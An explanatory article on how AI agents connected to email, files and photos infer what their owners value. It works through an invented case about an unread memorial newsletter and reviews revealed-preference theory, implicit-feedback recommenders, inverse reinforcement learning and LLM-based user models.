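# Inferring what a person values from the digital traces an agent can see

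## What an agent can see, and what it is trying to infer

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to operate other software. Many people now connect one to their email, files, calendar and photos, and then give it short instructions such as "find somewhere for dinner on Friday", "clear out my inbox" or "tell me what I need to deal with this week". These instructions leave out most of what the agent needs to know, so it infers what the account owner cares about from their digital traces. These are the records that ordinary use of a device or service leaves behind, such as emails, receipts, calendar entries and clicks.

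Shops and streaming services have made such inferences for decades, but a bad film recommendation does little harm. An agent with access to a mailbox may be able to delete, send and cancel things, so if it misjudges the owner, it can do damage before the owner finds out.

### What the agent can read

Agents' access to personal data grew quickly in 2026. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* lists the apps its assistant Gemini can connect to: Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Contacts, Photos, Maps, Shopping, YouTube and Wallet, which includes payment methods and any bank accounts the owner has linked. AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search, can also draw on personal accounts. In November, Stein announced in *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours* (2026) that people can now connect Wallet, Drive and the Gemini app to it as well. On September 14, Apple released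 Siri AI, the rebuilt version of its voice assistant, which it describes as able to search messages, emails and photos and to act across apps (Apple, 2026).

These tools are for ordinary users as well as enthusiasts. *ChatGPT finally gets the iCloud Mail and Calendar plugins* (Mangalam, 2026) reports that ChatGPT can search Apple's mail and calendar services on every plan, including the free one. Fortune (2026) described Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent that works inside a user's own files, as a product for non-technical people.

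An account usually reveals more than its name suggests. A mailbox contains bank notifications, so an agent that can read it can also see some of the person's finances, and photos record where people took them, as Fortune pointed out. But no agent sees kitchen-table conversations or cash purchases, and some content is missing for technical reasons. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude reads only the text of a Google Drive document and ignores any pictures.

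The owner has to turn on the connection, and reading and changing data require separate permissions, called scopes. OpenAI's help page for its Google apps describes a user who can view a file through ChatGPT but gets an error when ChatGPT tries to update it. With the right permissions, Claude can send and forward mail, delete calendar events and move files to the trash. By default it asks the owner to approve each action. In Auto mode it can act without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions.

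### How it reads

A language model can only work on a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Personal records are far too big to fit, so an agent does not read a mailbox from beginning to end. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) gives the window of Google's Gemini 3 as a million tokens (word fragments, so perhaps 750,000 English words) and says that one person's emails and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude.

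So the agent searches. If the owner asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip, the model searches recent mail for the hotel booking by issuing a tool call, which is a structured request that another program carries out. It may also search for the flight's arrival time, and for past restaurant reservations to get an idea of what the owner likes. Some of these searches match words. Others use dense retrieval, in which software turns each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then fetches the passages closest to the query. A search for "anniversary dinner" can then find an email that contains neither word. The results may still be too long, so a further step, which Google calls context packing, picks out and condenses the pieces that seem relevant before the model writes its answer.

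The agent selects records before it does most of its reasoning, so a record that its search does not return cannot affect the conclusion, however much that record would have changed it.

Products differ in when they read the owner's data. Claude looks in the owner's accounts only when a request calls for it. An ordinary ChatGPT connection does not create a standing index of the owner's mail, but ChatGPT can start work without a fresh request when a new email matches a sender or subject line the owner has chosen. Siri works from a semantic index, a catalogue arranged by meaning, which the news site MacRumors says covers emails, texts, files, photos and notes. An owner can ask Siri which film her brother told her to watch last week. Viticci (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, counts this "built-in knowledge graph about you" among the advantages that make up for a weaker underlying model.

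Most assistants also keep a user model, a stored set of conclusions about one person, and consult it alongside the records or instead of them. ChatGPT's first user model, in 2024, mostly stored what people asked it to remember. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the replacement, a background process that reads past conversations, writes its own summary of the person and updates it over time. For example, a note about going to Singapore in July becomes a note about having gone. Gemini draws what Google calls insights from connected apps, including guesses from the photo library about the owner's interests and relationships.

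A note can outlast the record it was based on. Google warns that if the owner deletes something in a connected app, Gemini may not reflect the change for days. Disconnecting a Google account from ChatGPT does not automatically remove the memories ChatGPT has already saved. A mistaken conclusion drawn from an email can therefore keep affecting answers after the email is gone.

### Facts, habits, preferences and values

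Suppose a woman called Ruth orders a curry from the same restaurant nearly every Thursday. The receipts give her address, which is a fact about her. They also show a habit, which is something she does regularly, whether or not she would choose it if she stopped to think. They are weaker evidence of a preference, which is what she would pick over something else in a given situation. She may like this curry better than anything from the Thai place next door, or she may never have looked at the Thai menu.

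A person's values are what she considers important across situations and would stand by on reflection. Her receipts for Thursday takeout would look the same whether she cares about keeping a local family business open, wants the evening free for her daughter, or wishes she cooked more and feels slightly ashamed of ordering.

Products tend to group these things together. OpenAI lists three forms that a preference can take: an instruction about how to respond, a personal preference or constraint such as being vegetarian, and an "implicit preference" such as living near San Francisco. But living near San Francisco is a fact, and the wish for nearby restaurants is a guess based on it, though usually a good one. Being vegetarian is harder to classify, because it is a matter of taste for one person and a conviction about animals for another. An agent can book the same dinner for both, but the difference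 matters when it has to choose a pair of shoes and the best ones are leather.

Storing records and conclusions separately is a sensible precaution. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) treats an observation as a factual record and a proposition as an inference that carries a confidence score and a rating for how fast it goes stale. This separates evidence from inference better than it separates habits from values, since "Ruth orders curry on Thursdays" and "Ruth wants her Thursdays free" would both be stored as propositions.

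### Implicit and explicit feedback

Implicit feedback is behaviour that a system treats as a sign of preference, such as opening, buying, keeping or deleting something. Explicit feedback is what a person says outright, in a rating, an instruction or an answer to a question. ChatGPT collects some explicit feedback through its memory controls. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that users can correct a remembered detail, mark a source as relevant or not relevant, or choose "Don't mention this again".

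Implicit feedback is appealing because it accumulates all day without any effort from the owner, but one act can have many reasons. For example, Google's list of known errors for Personal Intelligence, its feature for connecting accounts to Gemini, includes treating a gift receipt as evidence of the buyer's own taste. What a person did not do is even weaker evidence. The owner may leave an email unopened because it bores her, the subject line told her all she needed, she is saving it for the weekend, or she cannot face it.

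Explicit feedback is often better for determining the reason, but it is much scarcer and covers only what somebody thought to ask or mention. It can also be ambiguous. A user who selects "Don't mention this again" might mean that the detail is false, or that it is true and painful.

### The swimming-club bulletin

In an invented case, Ruth gets an email bulletin on the first of every month from a swimming club in the town where she grew up. She has not opened one in three years. She tells her agent to unsubscribe her from the newsletters she never reads and to delete the old issues.

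The bulletin's surface category, the type it appears to belong to from visible features such as sender, format and age, is newsletter. It comes through a bulk-mail service, has an unsubscribe link, and mostly lists lane closures and gala dates. Ruth lives two hundred miles away and does not swim. An agent that relied on these features would group the bulletin with the shoe-shop promotions, and the thirty-six unopened copies and Ruth's own instruction would support that choice.

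Ruth's father ran the club for twenty years. He died three years ago, and each summer the bulletin names the winner of the club's race in his memory. Ruth cannot bring herself to read the bulletin, but she is glad it comes. If it stopped, she would feel she had lost one of her last connections to him.

Other traces could reveal this. Her father signed his old emails with his title at the club. Her photo library shows the same man by the same pool, summer after summer. The eulogy she wrote, saved in her files, mentions the club several times. Every 14 March, his birthday, her bank notifies her of a small donation to the club. Her full mail record shows that she opened every issue until the month of the funeral and none afterwards, which is not how people usually lose interest in a newsletter. Last year she unsubscribed by hand from a dozen other lists but kept this one.

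A well-behaved agent could miss every one of these clues. If asked to clear out unread newsletters, it would search for unread newsletters, and nothing in the request would point it to the photo library or the eulogy. Anthropic says that Claude retrieves the minimum information a request needs, and most owners would prefer that to an agent that goes through the family photographs to tidy an inbox.

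Ruth's instruction was an underspecified request, meaning that it left out details that determine the right action. One is the club's connection with her father, which is an inferable detail because the agent can learn it from her history. Another is what she wants done about the bulletin. This is an ask-only detail because no record contains it, so even a complete search would not settle it. The traces are consistent with her wanting the bulletin left alone, wanting it moved to a folder where she doesn't have to see it, or having decided this evening that three years is long enough.

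### What to check an inference against

Suppose the agent concludes that Ruth does not care about the bulletin. Researchers have four standards for testing a conclusion like that, and they give different results in Ruth's case.

The most convenient test is to hold back the later part of the record and see whether the system can predict the choices in it. An agent that predicts Ruth will leave each month's bulletin unopened will keep being right, and would score very well while being wrong about what she values. Acting on the prediction also spoils the test. Once the agent has unsubscribed her, she has no more bulletins to open, so the record can no longer reveal the agent's mistake.

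Self-report means a person's own answers about what they value, usually from a questionnaire. It comes closer to what a value is, and it is the most common standard for judging inferred values. Ruth would probably put family near the top. But questionnaires are general, so hers would not mention a swimming club. People also answer partly as the person they would like to be.

A researcher can instead show people the inference and ask whether it is true. Shaikh and colleagues had 18 people judge statements that their system had drawn from each person's email. They rated 76.15% of the statements accurate on average, and all of those in which the system had the highest confidence. That is impressive for email alone, but a statement can be accurate and still be unsafe to act on. Ruth would agree with the statement "Ruth is not interested in swimming", yet an agent that relied on it would still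 delete the wrong thing. The score also doesn't fall when the system misses something, since people only judge the statements it produced.

In a synthetic test, a researcher invents a person, writes the mailbox, plants the clues and fixes the right answer in advance. This makes scoring exact and protects real people's privacy, but the researcher also decides which clues exist. Ruth is one such invented person. Her eulogy mentions the club because the example required it. A real mailbox might contain no eulogy or donation, and the father might have signed his emails "Dad".

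### Four views

What an agent ought to make of a mailbox like Ruth's is in dispute, and four views cover most of the ground:

- Behaviour is the best evidence of what a person cares about, and the cure for a mistake like the one about the bulletin is more records and better inference from them.
- Choices and values come apart, so a system could predict everything a person will do and still not know what that person would stand by.
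- An item's importance lies in its owner's relation to it (who sent it, whom it commemorates, what it is for) and not in its type or in how often the owner opens it.
- The agent should ask, because the detail that decides the right action is often in no record at all.

Someone could hold more than one of these views, for example that an item's importance lies in the owner's relation to it and that enough mail and photos will reveal that relation. The sharpest disagreement is over whether the records contain the answer at all. If they don't, more records of behaviour may only make the agent more confident in a wrong conclusion, as thirty-six unopened bulletins would. People also disagree about whether an agent is right about Ruth when it predicts what she does next or when it reaches the conclusion she would endorse on reflection. The remaining disagreements are more practical and concern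 whether an agent in the middle of a routine task can tell that one newsletter out of fifty is the exception, and how many questions Ruth would answer before deciding that it was quicker to clear the inbox herself.

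## The view that behaviour is the best evidence

Ruth's case is consistent with the view that behaviour is the best evidence of what a person cares about. On this view, the agent went wrong because it looked at little besides thirty-six unopened emails. Ruth also donates every March, and she stayed subscribed to the bulletin when she unsubscribed from a dozen other lists. An agent that gave all this behaviour its proper weight would have kept the bulletin. It is hard to work out how much weight a purchase, an opened email or a kept file deserves, and researchers have long studied the problem.

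### Why watch people instead of asking them

The classic statement of this view comes from the American economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 proposed a theory of consumer choice that made no appeal to consumers' thoughts or feelings. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, economists say she has a "revealed preference" for the one she bought. Samuelson required only that her choices be consistent. If she bought A when she could have afforded B, she should not later buy B when she can afford A. An economist can check this from prices and receipts, without asking her anything.

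The requirement is stricter than it sounds. If Ruth buys a curry one Thursday and a Thai meal the next, at the same prices, she has broken it, though most people would just say she likes variety.

Still, choices have an obvious advantage over answers because people have to give something up to make them. Ruth pays for her curry, but a person can tell a survey that she prefers home cooking without giving up anything.

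People also can't list most of what they want. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) that people easily forget a preference when the world already satisfies it. Someone who sends a household robot to the far door doesn't think to tell it to avoid the vase on the way. Likewise, Ruth had no reason to tell anyone that she wanted a bulletin to arrive every month without her doing anything.

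### The standard formula for implicit feedback

Recommender systems, which suggest products and films, apply this idea on a huge scale. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) set out what became a standard method for learning from implicit feedback. *Revisiting the Performance of iALS on Item Recommendation Benchmarks* (Rendle, Krichene and colleagues, 2021) still described it as a popular baseline, a method against which researchers compare new ones.

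For each person and each item, the method starts from r, a count of what the person did, such as how many times she bought a product. It turns r into two numbers. The preference, p, is 1 if r is above zero and 0 if it isn't. The confidence, c, is

c = 1 + αr

where α is a constant that sets how fast confidence grows. Hu and colleagues got good results with α = 40. One purchase then has a confidence of 41, and an item the person has never seen has a confidence of 1.

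The program next gives each person a list of numbers, typically between 20 and 200 of them, and each item a list of the same length. To predict a person's preference for an item, it multiplies the two lists together, number by number, and adds up the results. It adjusts all the lists to make the following total as small as possible, where the sum runs over every pair of person and item:

sum of c × (p − predicted p)² + a penalty that keeps the numbers small

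Suppose Ruth, who has no interest in fishing, buys a fishing reel for her brother's birthday. The program had predicted a preference of 0.1, but p is now 1, so the error is 0.9. Squaring that error and multiplying by the confidence of 41 adds about 33 to the total, while the same error on something she has never bought would add only 0.81. The program therefore shifts Ruth's numbers towards those of people who fish, and it may start recommending waders to her. The coffee she has bought four times has a confidence of 161, so the reel counts for about a quarter as much as the coffee.

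The formula does not distinguish a gift from a purchase for oneself. Hu and colleagues list gifts as a source of noise, along with viewers who fall asleep in front of the television. They give more weight to repeated events, because a single event can happen for many reasons, but one that recurs is more likely to reflect what the person likes. Ruth will probably not buy another reel until her brother's next birthday, while her coffee purchases will keep accumulating.

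They also treat a higher count as stronger evidence that a person likes something, but not as evidence that she likes it more, since she may watch her favourite film once and a series she quite likes every week. The preference is 1 in both cases.

Suppose the program counts Ruth's bulletin as one item and her mail goes back to two years before the funeral, a period in which she opened all 24 issues. The formula then gives a preference of 1 with a confidence of 961, which would put the bulletin among her best-supported preferences. If the program has only the last three years of mail, the preference is 0, but with a confidence of 1, the lowest possible. So a standard behavioural method would not have given the agent good grounds for deleting anything. But it would also assign 961 to a knitting newsletter that Ruth read for two years and then lost interest in.

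Hu and colleagues tested the method on four weeks of television viewing from about 300,000 set-top boxes, covering some 17,000 programmes. They ranked the programmes by how likely each household was to watch them the following week, excluding those it had already watched because they are easy to predict. On average, a random ranking would put the programmes people went on to watch halfway down the list. Ranking by general popularity put them 16.46% of the way down, and the new method put them 8.35% of the way down.

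The confidence numbers account for a good part of this. With lists of 100 numbers, the full method scored 8.56%, and a version that used only the ones and zeros scored 10.49%. (For television the team used a logarithmic version of the confidence formula, since some recorders had logged the same programme hundreds of times.)

They also corrected for televisions that somebody had left on. When a household stayed on one channel, the third programme in a row counted half as much as it otherwise would, and the fifth about a hundredth as much. A defender of behavioural evidence would want to treat gifts the same way. The shop may know that Ruth paid for wrapping and sent the reel to another address, and a program could learn to discount such purchases.

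One result suggests that more records don't always correct mistakes. Except for households with almost no viewing history, the predictions were about equally good however much television a household watched. Hu and colleagues had expected them to improve with more viewing, and suspected that several people were sharing a set in the households that watched the most. Extra records help only if they are about the right person, and shopping records can have the same problem because many families share an account.

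### Early programs for calendars and inboxes

Researchers applied the same approach to personal records long before language models. *Experience With a Learning Personal Assistant* (Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues, 1994) describes the Calendar Apprentice, a program that learned people's scheduling preferences from the meetings already in their calendars and used those preferences to suggest details of new meetings, such as their length.

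Ten years later, a group at Microsoft studied something closer to personal significance. For *Learning Predictive Models of Memory Landmarks*, Horvitz, Dumais and Koch (2004) asked five colleagues to go through several years of calendar entries, between 1,743 and 3,864 each, and mark the events that would serve as landmarks when they were looking for old files. A program then learned to predict the marks from about 30 properties of each event, such as its length, its location, who organized it and whether it recurred. It trained on 80% of each person's entries and predicted the rest with 78% to 95% accuracy, depending on the person.

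These percentages make the program look somewhat better than it is. People typically marked only two to four landmarks a week, so a program that answered "not a landmark" every time might also have done well. One participant's results are a better guide. When the program was set so that 90% of the events it displayed were real landmarks, it left out half of that participant's landmarks.

Rarity was a useful clue. Unusually long events and events in unusual places were more likely to be landmarks, and recurring meetings rarely were. This seems to hold across people to some extent. *Models of Memorability*, a companion paper by the same researchers that Microsoft posted online in 2016, pooled the marks of six people into one model, which predicted each person's marks with 86% to 92% accuracy. This evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from six people at one company. One participant's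 model also got just 12% right when tested on another's calendar.

Memorable events are also not quite the same as important ones. A weekly phone call to one's mother may be important, but it would score badly on this test because it recurs and has no unusual location.

In 2010 Google brought a learner of this kind to millions of mailboxes. *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, by Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, describes a feature that ranked each incoming message by the probability that the user would act on it within a set number of days. Opening a message, replying to it and correcting the system all counted as acting on it. Because the team defined importance by behaviour, the feature could work without asking anyone to label their mail. To score a message, the system added together a general model learned from all users and a personal model of how this user differed from them.

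The system was right about 80% of the time by its own definition of importance. On 160,000 messages that users had marked by hand, the general model was wrong 45% of the time. Adding the personal models reduced the error to 38%, and also giving each user a personal cut-off for importance reduced it to 31%. These error rates are high partly because people mostly mark messages that the system has already misjudged. The improvement is good evidence that one person's past behaviour contains information that other people's does not.

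Priority Inbox also ran into two limits. Users opened a lot of mail that was "interesting" but that they did not consider important. They also differed enormously in how much mail they wanted marked as important, and the team could not connect those differences with anything the users did. Even with data on millions of people's actions, Google had to let users adjust the cut-off by marking messages themselves.

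The feature was still useful. Among Google employees who received similar amounts of mail, the roughly 2,000 who used it spent 6% less time reading mail than those who didn't, and 13% less time reading unimportant mail.

### Allowing for mistakes

Samuelson's consistency rule leaves no room for mistakes, or for fancying a change. Computer scientists usually assume something looser, that people tend to choose what they value more but don't always manage it:

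P(a) ∝ exp(βU(a))

Here a is one of the options, U(a) is how much the person values it, and P(a) is the probability that she picks it. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the program divides by the total for all the options to make the probabilities add up to 1. β describes how reliably she picks what she values. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she nearly always picks the option she values most.

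Suppose Ruth values the curry one unit more than the Thai meal. With β = 1 she orders the curry 73% of the time, and with β = 3 she orders it 95% of the time. An occasional Thai order is therefore consistent with her preferring the curry.

A program can use this model in reverse, to infer what Ruth values from what she orders. Suppose it starts by giving equal probability to two hypotheses, that Ruth values the curry one unit more than the Thai meal and that she values it one unit less. With β = 1, a curry order is 2.7 times as likely under the first hypothesis, so a single order raises that hypothesis's probability from 50% to 73%. After five curry orders in a row, the odds in its favour are about 148 to 1.

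*Inverse reinforcement learning* extends the same reasoning from single choices to long sequences of actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns to act in ways that earn it the most reward. In the inverse version, the program observes someone's actions and works out which rewards would explain them.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) make probably the most general case for behavioural evidence in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They argue that almost anything a person does can be read as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed them. Someone who hits a robot's off switch could have let it continue, so the robot should infer that she prefers it to stop. Similarly, someone who retrieves an email from the trash could have left it there. A program can apply the same formula to all of these acts and to what the person says, updating a single estimate of what she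 wants. On this account, even answering a question is behaviour, which somewhat weakens the contrast between watching and asking.

The weak point, as Jeon and colleagues acknowledge, is that the program has to guess what the options were. If Ruth has never looked at the Thai menu, the curry was her only option, and she would have ordered it under either hypothesis. Five hundred orders would then be no evidence of which she prefers, yet a program that wrongly assumed she was choosing from both menus would be almost certain of her preference. The program also needs a value for β, and a proof discussed in the next section shows that choices alone cannot determine both how reliably a person chooses and what she wants.

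### What a kept folder can show

Shah and colleagues argue that the result of behaviour can be evidence even when nobody recorded the behaviour itself. If people have been living in a house for a while, its state already reflects what they want. In their main example, Alice has been walking around a room with a fragile vase in the middle, and the vase is intact. If she didn't care about the vase, she would probably have broken it by now, so she probably cares about it.

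Their algorithm takes a candidate set of rewards, simulates what Alice would have done if she had them, and computes how likely she was to leave the room as it is now. It then looks for the rewards that make the room's present state most likely. The team tried this in five small grid worlds, which are simple simulated rooms made of squares.

- In two of the rooms, the robot had to reach a door without breaking a vase or a toy train, though nobody had told it to spare them. It did so.
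- In an orchard, it saw two apples in a basket, inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, and picked more.
- In a room with a battery-powered train, it saw that one battery was gone and the train was running, and concluded that it should use the remaining battery to keep the train going.
- In the last room, the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, and the robot walked straight through it.

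The robot failed in the last room because an intact vase is only evidence if Alice had a real chance of breaking it. (When the researchers left the robot uncertain about where Alice had started, it considered routes that passed the vase, and avoided it.)

The same distinction is useful for files and mail, although Shah and colleagues did not test it on either. Ruth unsubscribed from a dozen lists in one go and must have come across the bulletin, but she left it alone, so it is like the vase in the middle of the room. A folder of old phone backups that she hasn't seen in six years is like the vase in the far corner, still there because nobody has been near it.

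The strength of the evidence also depends on what would have happened if the owner had done nothing. Email stays in an inbox until somebody removes it, so the presence of a message is weak evidence. Jeon and colleagues give the example of shoes lined up neatly by a front door. Somebody had to line them up, so somebody must have wanted them that way. If Ruth had created a folder, named it "Dad" and filled it by hand, that would be evidence of the same kind.

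How long a person has been acting also affects what an agent can infer. The longer the vase has survived, the surer the robot can be that Alice wants it whole. But if Alice has had a hundred turns and picked only two apples, she can't care very much about apples. Similarly, the three years Ruth has kept the bulletin are good evidence that she doesn't want it gone, but poor evidence that she wants the agent to do anything with it.

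All of this took place in tiny worlds whose rules the robot had been given in full. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the known rules with learned ones and got simulated robots to reproduce a specific skill after seeing a single moment of it. This is an advance, but the method is still far from being able to infer why somebody kept a folder.

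Shah and colleagues mention another difficulty that an agent would soon meet. Preferences inferred from the present state mostly favour leaving things as they are, but an instruction is usually a request to change something. "Clear out my inbox", for example, conflicts with nearly every preference an agent would infer from the state of the inbox. They combined the inferred and instructed rewards in a weighted sum, and suggest that a better robot might tell its user about the conflict and ask what to do.

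### General user models

Each program described so far needed records of a particular kind and format. A language model can read almost anything, so Shaikh and colleagues used one to build what they call a general user model, which turns screenshots, emails or any other record into plain English statements about a person. It has three main steps.

In the **Propose** step, the model reads a new observation, writes down its reasoning, and then writes a proposition about the user. It also rates its confidence in the proposition and the proposition's staleness, called decay, each from 1 to 10. For example, "is a PhD student" should last for years, and "is debugging a memory leak" perhaps for an afternoon.

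To retrieve related propositions, the system searches its existing ones for matching words, adjusts the results for age using the decay scores, and filters out near-duplicates. A language model then sorts the rest into identical, similar and unrelated.

In the revise step, the language model rewrites the new proposition and the related older ones, using the observations behind them, and gives them new scores. Confidence in a proposition can rise or fall. If it falls to zero, the system keeps the proposition but stops using it by default.

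In an example from the first author's own computer, the system recorded him switching between a draft paper and a video, and inferred that he periodically looked at ice cream recipes while writing, with a confidence of 6. Later it recorded him sending recipes to a colleague during a meeting, again with a confidence of 6. It combined the two into the proposition that ice cream recipes regularly distract him, with a confidence of 10. He agrees. But the records only show him looking at recipes and sending them, and the language model added the judgement that this is a distraction. The records would be much the same if he were planning to leave academia and open an ice cream shop.

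For Ruth, the retrieve step is the promising part. A proposition about the unopened bulletin and one about the eulogy would both contain the club's name, so even a simple word search could find both. The revise step might then produce something like "Ruth keeps the bulletin because of her father". This is the behavioural view's best hope, and it depends on the system having already read the eulogy.

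Each participant in the email study supplied the last 200 emails from their Gmail primary inbox. This left out messages that Gmail had sorted under Promotions or Social, which removed much of the mail that is easiest to misread. Even so, one participant reported that the system had used a phishing email to produce a fairly confident and quite wrong proposition about an interest. Others found that the system made too much of a single hobby or a recent purchase.

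Shaikh and colleagues also tested two cut-down versions of the system. With no retrieve or revise step, so that each email was processed on its own, 74% of the propositions were accurate. With revision but no proper retrieval, 73% were accurate. The differences from the full system's 76% are well within the margin of error, so connecting an email with the rest of the mailbox did not make the propositions noticeably more accurate.

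The full system's confidence scores were more trustworthy than those of the version without retrieval. The team measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the truth (1 for an accurate statement, 0 for an inaccurate one), so lower is better. The full system scored 0.17 and the version without retrieval 0.36. Most of the full system's remaining error came from too little confidence, which is safer than too much for an agent that can delete things. When participants compared propositions side by side, the full system's won 62% of the time, against 46% and 42% for the cut-down versions.

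The team then built an assistant on top of the model and installed it on five people's computers for five days. It only watched their screens on the first day, then also offered suggestions on the other four. Participants judged 79% of its propositions accurate, close to the email result, though the confidence scores were less reliable, with a Brier score of 0.28. They rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. One participant was moving house, and the assistant worked out the budget, the roommate and the date from conversations only half in English, then planned a schedule backwards from the move. Two of the five wanted to keep it. All five were acquaintances of the researchers or friends of acquaintances, so they were probably a forgiving audience, and five days is too short to show the effects of a wrong proposition that stays in the model for a year.

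### Facts or values

Many of the propositions in these studies are plain facts, such as that one participant works for a certain company or that another does research in civil engineering. People accepted these without hesitation, and one asked what was so special about them.

Other propositions sound more like values. From email alone, the system proposed that one person "values their privacy" and that another, who sometimes ordered food for delivery, valued convenience and was willing to pay for it. Nearly everybody would agree with the statement about privacy, so it doesn't distinguish that person from others. One participant recommended the system as a replacement for zodiac signs, which was a compliment, but people find horoscopes accurate too. The proposition about convenience is more specific, but it relabels a habit as a value, and the person might order delivery for another reason,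 such as a bad back.

Shaikh and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for facts and values. The email study's perfect score at top confidence may mostly reflect facts, because the instructions to the language model reserve scores of 8 and above for explicit, direct evidence. People may say outright in an email where they work, but they seldom say what they would stand by on reflection. In the five-day study, participants noticed that factual propositions tended to have higher confidence. In the email study, the uncomfortably perceptive propositions often had lower confidence. An agent that acted only on top-confidence propositions would therefore rely on the kind of knowledge the system is best at, and would have little guidance on anything like Ruth's bulletin.

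Values can still leave a usable trace. One participant in the five-day study loved planning trips, and the system had inferred this. When he was planning his honeymoon, the assistant offered a few ideas for the schedule and left the rest to him, although it could have produced a complete itinerary. An assistant with only the information that he had a honeymoon coming up and an unfinished schedule would probably have finished it for him.

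The system's deepest judgements also divided participants most. It inferred that one was unhappy at work, that another was stressed by unread email, and that a third put communication with an advisor first, and the participants marked all of these as correct. One of the five found such statements judgemental, two found them funny and didn't take them seriously, and the one with the unread email felt understood. The fifth began to think about why the advisor came first. Screenshots can show whose messages someone answers first, but whether she thinks that person should come first is a separate question, which this participant seems not to have considered until the system described that priority in writing.

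## The view that choices and values come apart

Critics of the behavioural view argue that an agent could have a complete record of what Ruth does and still be wrong about what she values, because quite different values can lead to the same behaviour. Economists and philosophers have argued over this since the 1970s, and one version of the claim now has a mathematical proof.

### Sen's objection

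The economist Amartya Sen made the classic case for this view in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). Samuelson's theory required a shopper's choices to be consistent, and Sen asked why anyone should expect them to be. If Ruth picks coffee over tea today, she has no reason to do the same tomorrow unless something lasting lies behind the choice, such as liking coffee more. The consistency requirement therefore implicitly assumed preferences, which Samuelson's theory was supposed to do without.

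Sen also argued that people often follow a rule instead of doing what they would like. Suppose two flatmates both hate washing up, and each does it every other night because that seems fair. Someone who saw only their behaviour might conclude that they enjoyed it.

In Sen's best-known example, a guest sees one apple left in the bowl and politely takes nothing, though he would have taken one if there had been two. His choices appear inconsistent because he prefers nothing to an apple in the first case and an apple to nothing in the second. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory leaves motives out of its definition of consistency. But the guest's choices only make sense to someone who knows his motive.

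Hédoin writes in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'* that Samuelson's modern defenders consider Sen's arguments harmless. They can reply by describing the options more finely, so that "the last apple" and "one of two apples" count as different things. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, discusses a similar case from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, about someone who drinks coffee one day and tea the next, when she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. Her choices are consistent if "tea before an important meeting" is a separate option. But someone has to know that this is the right description. An agent with access to her calendar could see the meeting, but probably not how coffee affects her.

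Beck also repeats an older objection that a choice shows a preference only if one knows what the person believed. In another of Thoma's examples, Sam mistakes wasabi for avocado cream and eats a whole spoonful. An observer who inferred that Sam likes wasabi would be wrong and would also predict Sam's next meal badly. Similarly, a woman who deletes a hospital's email about her appointment because it looks like a scam has not shown that she doesn't care about the appointment.

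Some recent defenders reply that economists use "preference" only as shorthand for a pattern in people's choices. That may be all an economist needs to forecast coffee sales, but it isn't enough for an agent that has to decide what to delete.

### Recommenders that only watch

*Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) brought the same argument to computer science, complaining that designers of recommender systems had stopped listening to users. Designers increasingly preferred clicks to ratings. They judged new versions by A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare their behaviour. If users' answers conflicted with their behaviour, designers usually ignored the answers.

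Ekstrand and Willemsen concede that this often works. They quote Xavier Amatriain, who had worked on recommendations at Netflix, as saying that implicit signals are "almost always" better than explicit ones. But they also recall a 2014 talk by Neil Hunt, then a Netflix executive, about the company's main measure of success, whether people watched films. This measure could not distinguish viewers who benefited from the service from those who were addicted to it.

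Ekstrand and Willemsen suggest two reasons why someone might say one thing and do another. She may not understand what she really wants, in which case a system should follow her behaviour rather than her words. Or she may be unhappy with her behaviour and want to change it, in which case following it will entrench the habit. Their examples include a social media feed full of "hate-reads" that a person keeps clicking on but wishes she didn't. A system that sees only her clicks can't tell which reason applies, because the clicks would be the same in both cases.

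They also describe a system that Starke and colleagues designed to help people save energy. The designers ranked energy-saving measures by difficulty, from switching off lights to buying an efficient washing machine, and the system suggested those that matched each person's ability. A system like this still learns from what people do, but it uses that information to work out what they could manage next. It also has to know that they want to save energy, which it can't learn from an electricity bill.

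### Two selves and one stream of clicks

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models mathematically how people's choices can differ from what they value. It begins with a party guest who has eaten nearly all the potato chips in front of him. A kind host might refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away.

The model splits a person into two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, and if it likes an item, the person moves on to the next one automatically. The reflective self decides whether to visit at all, and it can end the visit only when the impulsive self lets go. Four numbers describe what happens:

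- v is what each item is worth to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is what the person would get from spending that time on something else.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants another.
- p is the chance that the impulsive self carries on regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality "moreishness".

A visit has two parts. While the reflective self is interested, the person consumes 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that the impulsive self keeps going for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs W, because the person could have been doing something better. So

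expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose a man called Owen gets a daily email of celebrity gossip that links to an endless page of articles. Let v be 2, W be 1 and q be 0.75, so that on reflection Owen would like to read four articles and leave. The publisher keeps these numbers fixed and makes the articles increasingly moreish.

| Chance that the impulsive self carries on (p) | Articles read per visit | Benefit to Owen |
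|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
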